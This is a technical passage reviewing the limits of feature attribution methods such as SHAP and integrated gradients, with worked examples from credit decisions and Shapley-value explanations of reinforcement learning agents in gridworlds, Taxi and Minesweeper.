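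By the theorem, for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that share an attribution score. This is a stronger result than the expected one that a short summary of a model leaves something out.

The proof covers the marginal version of SHAP, and also the conditional version when features are independent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version otherwise, but leave it to future work.

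### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. In their simplified version of recourse, the user asks whether the output is higher on average just above the feature's current value than just below it. In detecting spurious features, she asks whether small changes to a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affect the output at all. Answering either question reliably would require her to distinguish pairs of behaviours that, by the theorem, she can't tell apart.

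A positive score therefore doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't show that the output is insensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that read Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the overall survival measure. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it concerns features that can take more than a few values, and a criterion is either applied or dropped. But contributions can also cancel for features with two values, so a Shapley value near zero still doesn't establish that a criterion has no effect.

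### Tests on eight data sets

The theorem does not show whether ordinary training produces models like A and B. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tables of data (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random starting points on each dataset, and explained 20 test examples per network. Test accuracy ranged from 80% to 100% on the seven classification tasks.

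The researchers found the right answer for each feature by running the network on 20 copies of the example, varying the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. In the recourse task, they compared the average output for the raised values with the average for the lowered ones. In the spurious-feature task, they counted a feature as influential if the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison group. They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using 40 cut-offs. For images, they sampled ten pixels at a time.

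SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, so those results are not evidence that SHAP is worse than the alternatives.

The recourse results for tabular data have another weakness. The test predicted that raising a feature would help if its score exceeded a cut-off, but this rule fails even for a linear model. A feature with a positive weight has a negative score whenever its value is below average, even though raising it would still raise the output. To recover the weight, the user must divide the score by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

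This may help explain their finding that integrated gradients generally did better with every feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. A feature's distance from its minimum is never negative, so in a linear model a nonzero score always has the same sign as the weight. Some of the failure on tables may therefore come from the prediction rule and not from the scores. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every rule.

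Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline changed the sign of most features' attribution scores, for the same model and input.

### What the user already knows

The theorem is a worst-case result. Attributions alone can't guarantee a right answer for every model in a rich class, but they may still often be right for the models people actually train. Users may also know something that rules out the models where attributions fail. If a user knows that the model is linear, she can calculate each feature's weight from its score as above, unless the feature's value is exactly its average.

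Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. When the input is 1 and the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models. For example, with n = 2, a = 1 and a baseline average of 0.6 for x², the slope is 1 but the score is −0.6.

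The proof also requires the baseline average of x itself to be 0, a condition missing from the statement. A single reference input of 0.8 meets the stated condition for n = 2 but not the missing one, and the signs then differ for only about 2% of models. The score behaves much more like a slope when the baseline is close to the input.

Using gradients also requires prior knowledge about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues state that gradients can perfectly answer questions about sufficiently small changes. This is true of any one differentiable model, but how small the change must be depends on the model, and their proposition uses the same distance for all models. For example, the constant function 0 and the function 100(x − 1)² both have a slope of zero at x = 1, but increasing x by 0.1 leaves the first at 0 and raises the second from 0 to 1.

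In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues centre their theory on the user's prior knowledge, which they represent as the set of models the user considers possible. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the explained prediction alone had not ruled out. This condition is weak, and they describe it as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

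Gradients don't meet this condition when the model can be any differentiable function, but they do when its slopes and how fast they change are limited. Marginal SHAP scores don't meet it when the model can be a decision tree of any depth. The scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite sample of other inputs in tiny regions and give them any outputs without changing the scores.

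Limiting the tree's depth to any K, however large, makes the scores informative, because the tree then has at most 2^K different outputs and can no longer fit every sample. For a depth of 30, the sample used in the argument has about a billion inputs, so an informative score may still be of little practical use.

Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of SHAP explanations is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that a feature is safe to discard if its score is zero at every combination of feature values. The two results are compatible because that condition covers far more than a finite sample. Günther and colleagues consider only conclusions that are certain, and don't address which conclusions many explanations could make probable.

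Even in additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions, attribution scores don't always show the effect of changing an input. A feature's marginal score in such a model is its function's value minus that function's average. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that a plot of the score against the feature's value then shows exactly how the prediction changes with the feature. For other models, it proposes checking whether the score varies little among nearby inputs that share the feature's value. But if each one-feature function in an additive model can be a tree of unlimited depth, Günther and colleagues show that a finite number of points on its plot guarantees nothing about the function's values between them, so the user has to know that the function doesn't change abruptly there.

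They don't conclude that explanations are wrong or useless. They accept them as rough guides for exploring data or debugging code, and object to relying on them in high-stakes decisions unless users also learn how simple or stable the model is. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead changes the method, keeping linearity and dropping completeness as too restrictive. (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), despite its name, proves something else, about ranking correlated features consistently across equally good models.)

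### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model can change a feature and see the effect on the output. In the recourse experiments, finding the right answer this way took 20 runs of the network per feature. The SHAP estimates for tabular data used 100 background rows and 500 subsets of features, or up to 50,000 runs per example.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a guarantee for this approach. Suppose the user knows that the output can't change by more than L times the change in a feature. She wants to detect any rise of at least ε when the feature increases by up to δ. She tries n random values in that range and reports an effect if the output rises in any of them. The test never reports a rise that isn't there, and they give its sensitivity as

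1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a sensitivity above 90%. If ten features may change together, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) = 0.4 becomes 0.4¹⁰, and the formula gives a requirement of about 22,000 runs, which the paper rounds to 20,000.

These numbers are too low for the worst case. The formula assumes that the values producing a rise lie well inside the range. If the largest rise is at an end of the range, only half as many values reveal it, and one feature needs 11 runs. Ten features need over 22 million runs if the largest rise is at an end of every feature's range. Testing the ten features one at a time would take only 110 runs, but it would miss effects that appear only when several features change together.

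In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) query the model directly to help people who have been refused credit. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of permitted changes to it that would lead to approval. In their example, an applicant with three existing loans could reduce the number to two, one or none. The model would approve her with two or none but not with one, so the number of loans has a score of 2/3. Her age has a score of zero because she can't choose to change it.

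They compared this with the common practice of telling rejected applicants the features with the largest attributions, up to four per person. For logistic regression models on three public data sets, the results were:

| Share of rejected applicants | heloc | german | givemecredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could get approval by changing one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| LIME lists at least one such feature | 7.3% | 8.3% | 34.5% |
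| SHAP lists at least one such feature | 22.7% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| SHAP does, when limited to features people can change | 29.7% | 34.9% | 66.9% |

The top row shows the most that any list of single features could achieve. On the heloc data, SHAP therefore helped about 55% of the people it could have helped, and LIME about 18%. Logistic regression is linear before its final conversion to a probability, so these failures can occur without the complicated models in the impossibility theorem. SHAP and LIME don't account for which changes are possible or whether a change is large enough to reverse the decision.

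Advice to change a responsive feature can still be poor if the applicant doesn't know how far to change it. In a further test with a boosted-tree model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. The model would approve her if she reduced this to 66%, but not if she reduced it to 55%.

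## Credit for a score and credit for the decision based on it

A model's score often matters only because someone acts on it. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula 0.6a + 0.2b and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. The features a and b are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

An applicant with a = 1 and b = 1 scores 0.8, while the average score is 0.4. Each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so a gets 0.3 and b gets 0.1.

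We can also treat the decision as the output, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If a = 1, the score is 0.6 or 0.8, and if a = 0, it is 0 or 0.2. The lender therefore approves exactly the half of applicants who have a = 1. The decision's attributions are 0.5 for a and 0 for b. So b gets a quarter of the credit for the score even though it never changes a decision.

The score's attributions are the same whatever threshold the lender uses, but the decision's are not:

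| Threshold | Who gets approval | Credit for the score (a, b) | Credit for the decision (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Anyone with a = 1 or b = 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 1/8, 1/8 |
| 0.5 | Anyone with a = 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 1/2, 0 |
| 0.7 | Only those with a = 1 and b = 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 3/8, 3/8 |

The feature with the most credit for the score may have no effect on the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example with the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, a decision threshold of 1 and a reference input of all zeros. When all three features are 1, the score is 22, and the attributions for A₁, A₂ and A₃ are 6, 6 and 10. But A₃ affects the score only if A₁ or A₂ is 1, and in that case the score reaches the threshold without A₃, so the attributions for the decision are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

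Attributing the decision instead of the score fixes this problem, but positive and negative contributions can still cancel, as they can in Shapley attributions generally. In another of their examples, changing A₃ alone reverses the decision, yet A₃ gets zero credit. This is because adding A₃ turns a refusal into an approval in two of the six orders in which the features can be added, does the opposite in two others, and has no effect in the remaining two.

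Even attributions for the decision don't show an applicant what to change. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on LendingClub data and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 23%. For one refused applicant, they considered only the loan amount and her income, and compared each with its average. Changing either to its average would have been enough for approval, and each got an attribution of 0.5. They then lowered the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points. She would now have had to change both, but each attribution was still 0.5.

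They recommend listing the smallest sets of features whose change would reverse the decision. These are contrastive explanations in which each feature can change only to one chosen value. SHAP ranked the same features as most important for two refused applicants in their study, but one applicant had six such sets and the other had fifteen, and only one set was common to both.

### Actions as decisions

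An agent that chooses the action with the highest predicted value also bases its decision on scores. Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the current state of its environment, such as its position on a grid, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which may be negative, and the environment moves to a new state. The features here are the components of the state, such as the two coordinates of the position.

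The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward from some point onward, often with less weight on later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

The state value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every state. An agent that knows the optimal policy's action values can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value. Q-learning, a common training method, estimates these values from experience.

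The action values correspond to the lender's scores, but the agent compares the values of several actions with each other, while the lender compares one score with a threshold. A feature can therefore have a large effect on the action values without affecting the agent's choice.

### Features that move every action's value

Suppose a state has two features, x and y, and the action values have the form

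Q(s, a) = g(x) + h(y, a).

The term g(x) is the same for every action, so the best action is the one with the largest h(y, a). But in the marginal version, attributing Q(s, a) gives x a score of g(x) − E[g(X)], which can be much larger than the score of y, even though y alone determines the best action.

For example, a delivery robot chooses between a left road and a right road, and one of them is always closed. Let y be 1 if the left road is closed and 0 if the right road is. Choosing the open road adds 1 to the robot's return. Let x be 1 if the customer will pay a bonus of 10, which the robot gets whichever road it takes. If x and y are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the attributions at (1,1) are:

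| Output | Value at (1,1) | Average value | Credit for x | Credit for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of going right | 11 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Value of going left | 10 | 5.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Right minus left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows each feature's credit for the gap between the two action values. Because Shapley values are linear, this is the feature's credit for one action value minus its credit for the other. The bonus contributes 5 to both, so its credit for the gap is zero. Someone who looked only at the first row might wrongly conclude that the robot went right because of the bonus.

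This cancellation is guaranteed only in the marginal version. If x and y agree 90% of the time, the conditional version gives 0.4 to x and 0.6 to y, because knowing about the bonus helps an observer guess which road is closed.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found the same problem in chess with methods that don't use Shapley values. In one position, the chess program Stockfish moves a white bishop to a square where it traps Black's queen and a rook. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move by about the same amount. Earlier methods measured how much removing a piece changed the value of the position or of the chosen move, so they marked White's queen as important.

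*Explain Your Move* converts the action values into shares, exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), where the sum is over all actions b. Adding the same amount to every action value multiplies the top and bottom by the same number, so the shares don't change. Removing the queen therefore has little effect on the bishop move's share, but removing the knight that protects the bishop lowers it a lot. The method also gives less weight to pieces whose removal changes how the other moves compare with one another.

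Puri and colleagues gave forty fairly strong players fifteen chess puzzles. The players solved 72% of the puzzles when this method highlighted the important pieces, and 57% with no highlighting. With highlighting from the two earlier methods, they solved 41% and 25%. The paper's text describes the method with the 25% result as slightly better than no highlighting, which these figures contradict. The new method still removes only one piece at a time, so it can miss two pieces that do the same job, just as hiding one feature at a time fails for "1 OR 1".

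### Counterfactual Shapley values

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, use Shapley values to divide the gap between the best action and an alternative. For each subset S of the features, the payoff is

Q_S(s, a*) − Q_S(s, a),

where a* is the best action, a is the alternative, and Q_S comes from a network trained with only the features in S. A variant averages the gap over all actions. The gap can also be between the values of the two states that the actions lead to, which is convenient when the next state is easy to predict. Shi and Liu (2025), in *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, published a later version of the work. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) also explains contrasts between actions, but with gradients from a substitute model.

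This method trains a new network for each subset of features, so it is neither the marginal nor the conditional version. An agent trained without a feature may learn a different strategy from the original agent, so the scores partly describe these other agents. The empty set also has a payoff of zero, so the feature scores add up to the whole gap rather than to its difference from the average gap.

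Both choices affect the results in Shi and colleagues' first test. The environment is a three-by-three grid where moving right is the best action in every square, so neither the row nor the column can change the best action. But when they compare moving right with moving up in the centre square, the row gets 1.1 and the column gets 0.9. When they compare moving right with moving down in the top-left square, the row gets −1.1 and the column gets 3.1.

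The row gets credit because this test compares the values of the next states, which are in different rows. Moving right from the centre keeps the agent in the middle row, while moving up takes it to the top row. With both coordinates known, a state's value depends only on its column. But networks given only the row learned different values for different rows, and the row's score includes this difference.

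The column gets credit mainly because the empty set has a payoff of zero. In every square, moving right scores 2 more than moving up. The marginal and conditional versions measure from the average of this gap, which is also 2, so they would give both coordinates zero credit.

Another of their tests uses a taxi that must pick up a passenger and deliver her. In one state, the taxi has reached the destination with the passenger on board, and the best action is to drop her off. In the averaged variant, the taxi's two coordinates score −1.3 and −0.4, the passenger's location scores −0.02, and the destination scores 0.2. The taxi's location and the destination are both pivotal, because dropping her off anywhere else would be a mistake, but Shi and colleagues conclude that the destination is the crucial feature.

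### Gridworld-A

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives a simpler example in which a feature gets credit for an action's value but affects neither the action nor the return. Gridworld-A has two columns and three rows. The agent starts in either bottom square with equal probability, and an episode ends when it reaches either top square. Each action gives a reward of −1, reaching the top gives a reward of 10, and rewards are not discounted. The best action is always North.

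From a bottom square, the agent needs two moves, so its return is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. From a middle square, it needs one move, and its return is 9. An action that would take it off the grid costs 1 and leaves it where it is. The action values are therefore:

| State | x | y | North | East | South | North minus East | North minus South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
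| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Each episode passes through one bottom square and the middle square above it, so the agent is in each of the four states equally often. An observer who knows neither coordinate therefore expects North's value to be 8.5.

In state 1, x and y are both 1. If the observer learns y first, she knows that the agent is in the bottom row, and her expectation falls from 8.5 to 8. Learning x then changes nothing. If she learns x first, the agent could be in state 1 or state 3, so her expectation stays at 8.5, and learning y then lowers it to 8. Learning y lowers her expectation by 0.5 in both orders, so y scores −0.5 and x scores 0.

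These scores correctly explain the prediction, because the bottom row is one step further from the goal. But y doesn't affect the agent's actions or how well it performs. If the agent couldn't observe y, it would still go North from state 1 and get a return of 8.

Attributing the gap between North and East solves the problem here, because the gap is 1 in every state and so neither coordinate gets any credit. But the gap between North and South is 1 in the bottom row and 2 in the middle row, averaging 1.5. In state 1, y again scores −0.5 because it affects the size of this gap, even though North is always better. The agent's choice between two actions depends only on which has the higher value, but attributing the gap also gives credit for its size.

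### A forced move that gets no credit

Features can also get no credit even when they determine the best action. Beechey and colleagues use the example of tic-tac-toe against an opponent that never makes a mistake. The features are the nine squares, each of which is X, O or empty. The agent plays X and gets a reward of −1 for losing and 0 for drawing. It can't win, but it always draws if it plays perfectly.

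Beechey and colleagues examine a position in which the opponent has marked two squares and threatens to complete a line through the bottom-centre square. The agent must block there or lose. The opponent's two marks make the block necessary, but when Beechey and colleagues attribute the state value to the squares, all nine get zero. This is because the agent draws from every state it reaches, so every state value is zero, and the average is also zero whichever squares are known.

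The action values do show the need to block, since blocking has a value of 0 and every other move has a value of −1. A method that compares actions could use this difference, but it would need a rule for illegal moves, because filling in missing squares can produce boards where the bottom-centre square is already taken.

### Hiding a feature from the predictor

Beechey and colleagues trace both examples to the same cause. When they attribute a state value, they use the conditional version, which averages V over the states in the agent's experience that share the known features. V is the expected return of an agent that observes every feature. The calculation therefore hides features only from an observer predicting the return, while the agent still sees them all.

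In the noughts and crosses position, an agent that couldn't see the opponent's marks might fail to block and lose. The calculation leaves out this effect because it never changes the policy. In Gridworld-A, the calculation credits y for improving the observer's prediction, although hiding y from the agent would make no difference.

The 2023 paper presents this as a limitation of earlier work. In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues treat predictions as worth explaining in their own right and call the zeros in noughts and crosses "correct". The 2025 framing is better because, if every game ends in a draw, nothing on the board helps predict the result. The mistake is to use these scores to explain the move, which needs a calculation that also hides features from the agent.

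A feature can be useful for prediction even if the agent ignores it. The 2025 paper describes a car that navigates by road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The car's expected return is 8 at the first sign, which shows right and 10 miles, and 9 at the second, which shows left and 2 miles. Either feature is enough to tell the two signs apart, so at the first sign each feature scores −0.25, half the difference between 8 and the average of 8.5. Distance gets half the credit even if the car follows the arrows and ignores the distances.

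Sometimes credit for a predicted return does match what the agent does. In another example from Beechey and colleagues, an agent has two dice and may re-roll either, both or neither. After each action, the game ends with probability 1/2, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the dice add up to at least 10. The best policy is to keep 5s and 6s and re-roll lower numbers. The one exception is a 4 when the other die is a 6, which the agent should keep because the dice already add up to 10.

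When the dice show a 3 and a 6, the expected return is 0.67, close to the average of 0.66. The 3 scores −0.22 and the 6 scores +0.23, and the agent re-rolls the 3. In all 36 states, a die's score is negative exactly when the best policy re-rolls it, because the agent can replace a die that lowers the expected return. In Gridworld-A, however, y's score is negative in the bottom row and positive in the middle row, and the agent goes North from both.

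Several earlier papers applied SHAP to value functions. Beechey and colleagues list two by Zhang and colleagues (2020, 2021) on emergency control of power grids and one on traffic lights. The traffic-light paper, *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* by Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), presents SHAP as a way to explain the policy of an agent trained by deep Q-learning, which estimates action values with a neural network. But a feature's credit for the value of one signal setting doesn't show that the feature affected the choice of setting. For example, heavy traffic on every road could lower the value of all the settings by the same amount, without changing which is highest. If each setting has SHAP scores computed from the same baseline, a user can subtract one setting's scores from another's to remove such shared effects.

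## Explaining an agent's actions and the return they earn

Learning which features an agent itself needs requires hiding them from the agent and working out how it would then act and what return it would earn. Beechey and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2023. Their longer framework, published in 2025, separates three things a user might want explained: the agent's behaviour (its choice of action), the outcome (the return it earns) and a prediction of that return.

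### Three games

Each of the three is a cooperative game whose players are the features of the current state s. The games differ in the payoff they give to a set C of known features.

In the behaviour game, the payoff is the probability that the agent takes a particular action a when it knows only the features in C. Beechey and colleagues fill in the hidden features with the conditional version. They average the trained policy π over all the states that share the known features, and weight each state by how often the agent visits it:

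π_C(s, a) = E[π(S, a) | S_C = s_C].

The agent acts as if it picked a random state from its experience that matched the features in C, then did what it normally does in that state. Among policies that use only these features, this one has action probabilities closest to the original ones, measured by average squared difference.

In the outcome game, the payoff is the expected return from s if the agent follows π_C whenever it is in s and its original policy everywhere else, so the return can change only because the agent acts differently in s. The prediction game is the attribution of state values described above. It hides features only from an observer.

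| Target | Payoff of a set of known features | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Probability of the action if the agent sees only those features | Actual probability minus the average probability over visited states |
| Outcome | Return from this state if the agent sees only those features here | Actual return minus the return from acting here with no features |
| Prediction | Return an observer expects from those features alone | State value minus the average state value |

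The outcome game gives sensible attributions in the two cases where attributing values went wrong. In Gridworld-A, both coordinates score zero because the agent goes North whatever it can see. In noughts and crosses, the opponent's two marks score highest.

### Two road signs

The car that navigates by road signs shows how the three games differ. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. Each action reduces the return by 1, and reaching the destination adds 10. At the first junction, turning left would also lead to the destination by a route of the same length. At the second, turning right would take the car off the map and end the trip.

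| Output | Nothing known | Direction only | Distance only | Both | Score of direction | Score of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First junction: return earned | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First junction: predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
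| Second junction: return earned | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second junction: predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The car passes each sign once per trip, so its probability of turning right is 0.5 when neither feature is known. Either feature is enough to identify the first sign. Whichever is added first therefore raises the probability to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each feature scores 0.25. Both turns earn 8, so the sign scores zero for the return, even though it determined the turn. Each feature scores negatively for the predicted return, because the first sign shows that the car is still far from its destination.

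A wrong turn at the second junction earns −1 instead of 9, so a car that turns at random earns 4 on average. Using the sign raises the average by 5, to 9, and each of the two features is credited with half of that increase.

This equal split depends on how the car is assumed to act when it can't see the whole sign. Suppose the car follows the arrow when it can see it and otherwise turns at random, even if it can see the distance. Seeing the distance alone then leaves the return at 4, so direction scores 5 and distance scores 0. Beechey and colleagues work through both cases, and their own formula gives the equal split because in the car's experience a distance of 2 miles always comes with a left arrow.

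### When the action and the return disagree

A feature can make both the best action and a bad one more likely. In another example from Beechey and colleagues, an agent moves clockwise around four squares, each with a number and a colour. In square 3, which is green, it should go North. The number identifies the square, but the colour doesn't, because square 4, where the agent goes West, is also green. When neither feature is known, each of the four actions has a probability of 1/4. Knowing only the colour raises the probabilities of North and West to 1/2 each. The colour therefore scores 0.125 for both North and West, while the number scores 0.625 for North and −0.375 for West.

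A feature's score for the best action doesn't show how much return the agent loses when that feature also makes bad actions more likely. Beechey and colleagues show this in Gridworld-C, where the agent may need to go North, East or West depending on the square. In state 5, the x coordinate gets more credit than y for the best action, North, but the two get equal credit for the return because seeing x alone also makes East, the worst action there, more likely. In state 2, the coordinates get equal credit for going North, but y gets more credit for the return because seeing x alone makes the agent more likely to go West, the worst action in that state.

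A feature can get negative credit for the return. In the Taxi task, the agent drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger and takes her to her destination. The reward is −1 for each step, 20 for a correct drop-off and −10 for trying to pick her up or drop her off in the wrong place. In one state where the passenger is still waiting, the destination has a negative outcome score because an agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is becomes more likely to drive towards the destination, when it should pick her up first.

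The destination's score is negative because it averages over cases where other features are hidden too. It doesn't mean that the agent would do better without seeing the destination. If the agent can see everything else, hiding the destination doesn't change the return, because the best way to the passenger is the same wherever she is going. Once the passenger is on board, her location (in the taxi) and the destination contribute most to the return.

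All three kinds of score can differ within one game. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a small version of Mastermind, in which it has three attempts to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. Each wrong guess lowers the agent's return by 1. After each guess, the game shows how many letters are in the right position and how many are correct but misplaced.

Before the first guess, the empty bottom row of the board gets positive credit for the choice of AA because it shows that the game has just begun. It gets no credit for the return because every first guess has the same expected return of −1. It gets negative credit for the predicted return because the start is a worse position than most.

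The clue after that guess is that one letter is in the right position. This clue gets positive credit for the second guess and for the return, because it narrows the code down to AB or BA. But it gets negative credit for the predicted return, because it lowers the return an observer would expect. If no letter had been in the right position, the code would have to be BB and the agent would make no more mistakes, whereas now the agent has an even chance of guessing wrong.

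### Hiding features in one state or in all of them

The outcome scores above are local, because features are hidden only in the state being explained. Beechey and colleagues also define global scores, for which features are hidden in every state, so the agent acts on partial information throughout. They average these scores over the states the agent visits. Someone deciding which of a car's sensors to improve would want the global scores, while someone investigating a single turn the car made would want the local ones.

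Gridworld-B shows the difference. The agent starts in the bottom-left square (state 1) or the bottom-right one (state 2) with equal probability. From state 1 it must go East, then North through states 2, 3 and 4 to the goal. A move into a wall gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it is.

State 1 accounts for a seventh of the agent's visits, so if the agent can see neither coordinate, it goes East there with probability 1/7 and otherwise bumps into the wall to the north. It needs seven tries on average, and its return from state 1 falls from 6 to 0. If it sees only y, it can't tell state 1 from state 2, which is twice as common, so it goes East with probability 1/3 and gets a return of 4. If it sees only x, it still gets the full 6. The local score is therefore 4 for x and 2 for y.

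| State | Share of visits | Local score of x | Local score of y | Global score of x | Global score of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2/7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In state 2, y has a negative local score because seeing it alone makes the agent more likely to go East by mistake. Its global score there is zero because y also helps the agent in states 3 and 4, which exactly offsets the harm.

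When each state is weighted by its share of visits, the global scores average 0.86 for x and 0.36 for y. Beechey and colleagues report 1.43 and 0.64. Swapping the shares of states 1 and 2 gives those averages, so this is probably a slip. Either way, x matters more than y.

Averaging doesn't work for the other two games. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour scores for any action average to zero over the states the agent visits, and so do its prediction scores. The average payoff over those states is the same whichever features are known, so a feature's positive and negative scores must cancel out. For example, the arrow on the road sign scores 0.25 for turning right at the first junction and −0.25 for turning right at the second.

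### The agent with hidden features is an imitation

The agents that act on partial information in these games are mathematical constructions that nobody has observed. Beechey and colleagues considered two other ways to build them. The first trains a new agent for each subset of features, as Shi and colleagues did. But training may not converge when important features are missing, and if the original agent was far from optimal, the new agents may have little in common with it. The second replaces each hidden feature with a special value meaning "unknown", but an agent trained without this value has not learned to treat it that way.

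Their construction requires no retraining and works for any policy, good or bad. *ReShap* (2026) uses it for another purpose, producing a simpler, interpretable policy from Shapley values for a trained policy's actions.

However, the closest imitation by squared error doesn't necessarily predict what the real agent would do if a sensor failed, and the size of the scores can depend heavily on which imitation is used. In state 1 of Gridworld-B, the imitation chooses at random on every try, so it eventually goes East. An imitation that always took its most probable action would go North forever and never reach the goal. An agent with a memory might try another direction after the first bump. The local score of 4 for x applies only to an agent that bumps into the same wall six times on average before it gets past.

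The construction can also give credit to a feature that the policy never reads. Beechey and colleagues say their car follows the arrows and doesn't use the distances, yet distance gets half the credit for both turns and half the credit for the return at the second junction. This car would drive exactly as before if someone painted over the distances. With the arrows painted over instead, it couldn't find its way, but the imitation could still navigate by the distances. The marginal version, which ignores the link between the two features, would give all the credit to the arrow.

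Beechey and colleagues still prefer the conditional version, for two reasons. They argue that neural network policies tend to use every available feature to some degree, so a feature that the policy ignores is rare outside contrived examples. The marginal version would also require evaluating the policy in states that can't exist, such as a right arrow with a distance of 2 miles, where its outputs may be meaningless.

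The second reason is strong for games such as Minesweeper, where most combinations of squares are impossible. The first is weaker, because the problem isn't limited to features with exactly zero influence. If the car's network gave the distance a tiny weight, the conditional version would still give it about half the credit. Beechey and colleagues let users choose the version and stress that they must understand its assumptions.

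The outcome scores show how much each feature would help someone who knew the agent's habits to imitate it successfully. *BXRL* (2026) extends these scores from the return to any numerical measure of behaviour. It describes the outcome scores as showing which features the agent relies on most for its performance, but "relies on" is too strong, as the road signs example shows.

### Testing an interpretation

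Even exact scores can mislead people who explain them too quickly. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues wrote that y contributed more than x to the taxi's return. They gave the plausible reason that an agent that sees only x may try to pick up a passenger in the wrong row and receive the penalty. They later found that they had accidentally swapped the two scores, and that x contributes more in the state where the passenger is waiting. Their reason described a real effect, but it covered only some of the subsets that the score averages over.

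They handled a puzzle in Minesweeper more carefully. Their version has a four-by-four grid with two hidden mines and about 175,000 possible states. Each square is a feature, which is either unopened or shows the number of neighbouring mines. In the two successive states they examined, the same square gets by far the most credit for the return. It is unopened in the first state, and the agent's best move is to open it. Only its number reveals where the second mine is, while several squares reveal the first.

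In the later of the two states, the unopened squares that hide mines have negative outcome scores. Beechey and colleagues guessed that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, which for these two squares would end the game. They checked this with the behaviour game, and each unopened square does get positive credit for the agent's opening it.

The check was worth making because, in the earlier state, one of the mined squares also gets positive credit for being opened, but its outcome score isn't negative. Seeing that it is unopened raises the probability of the best move much more than the probability of hitting the mine.

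### Skill and luck

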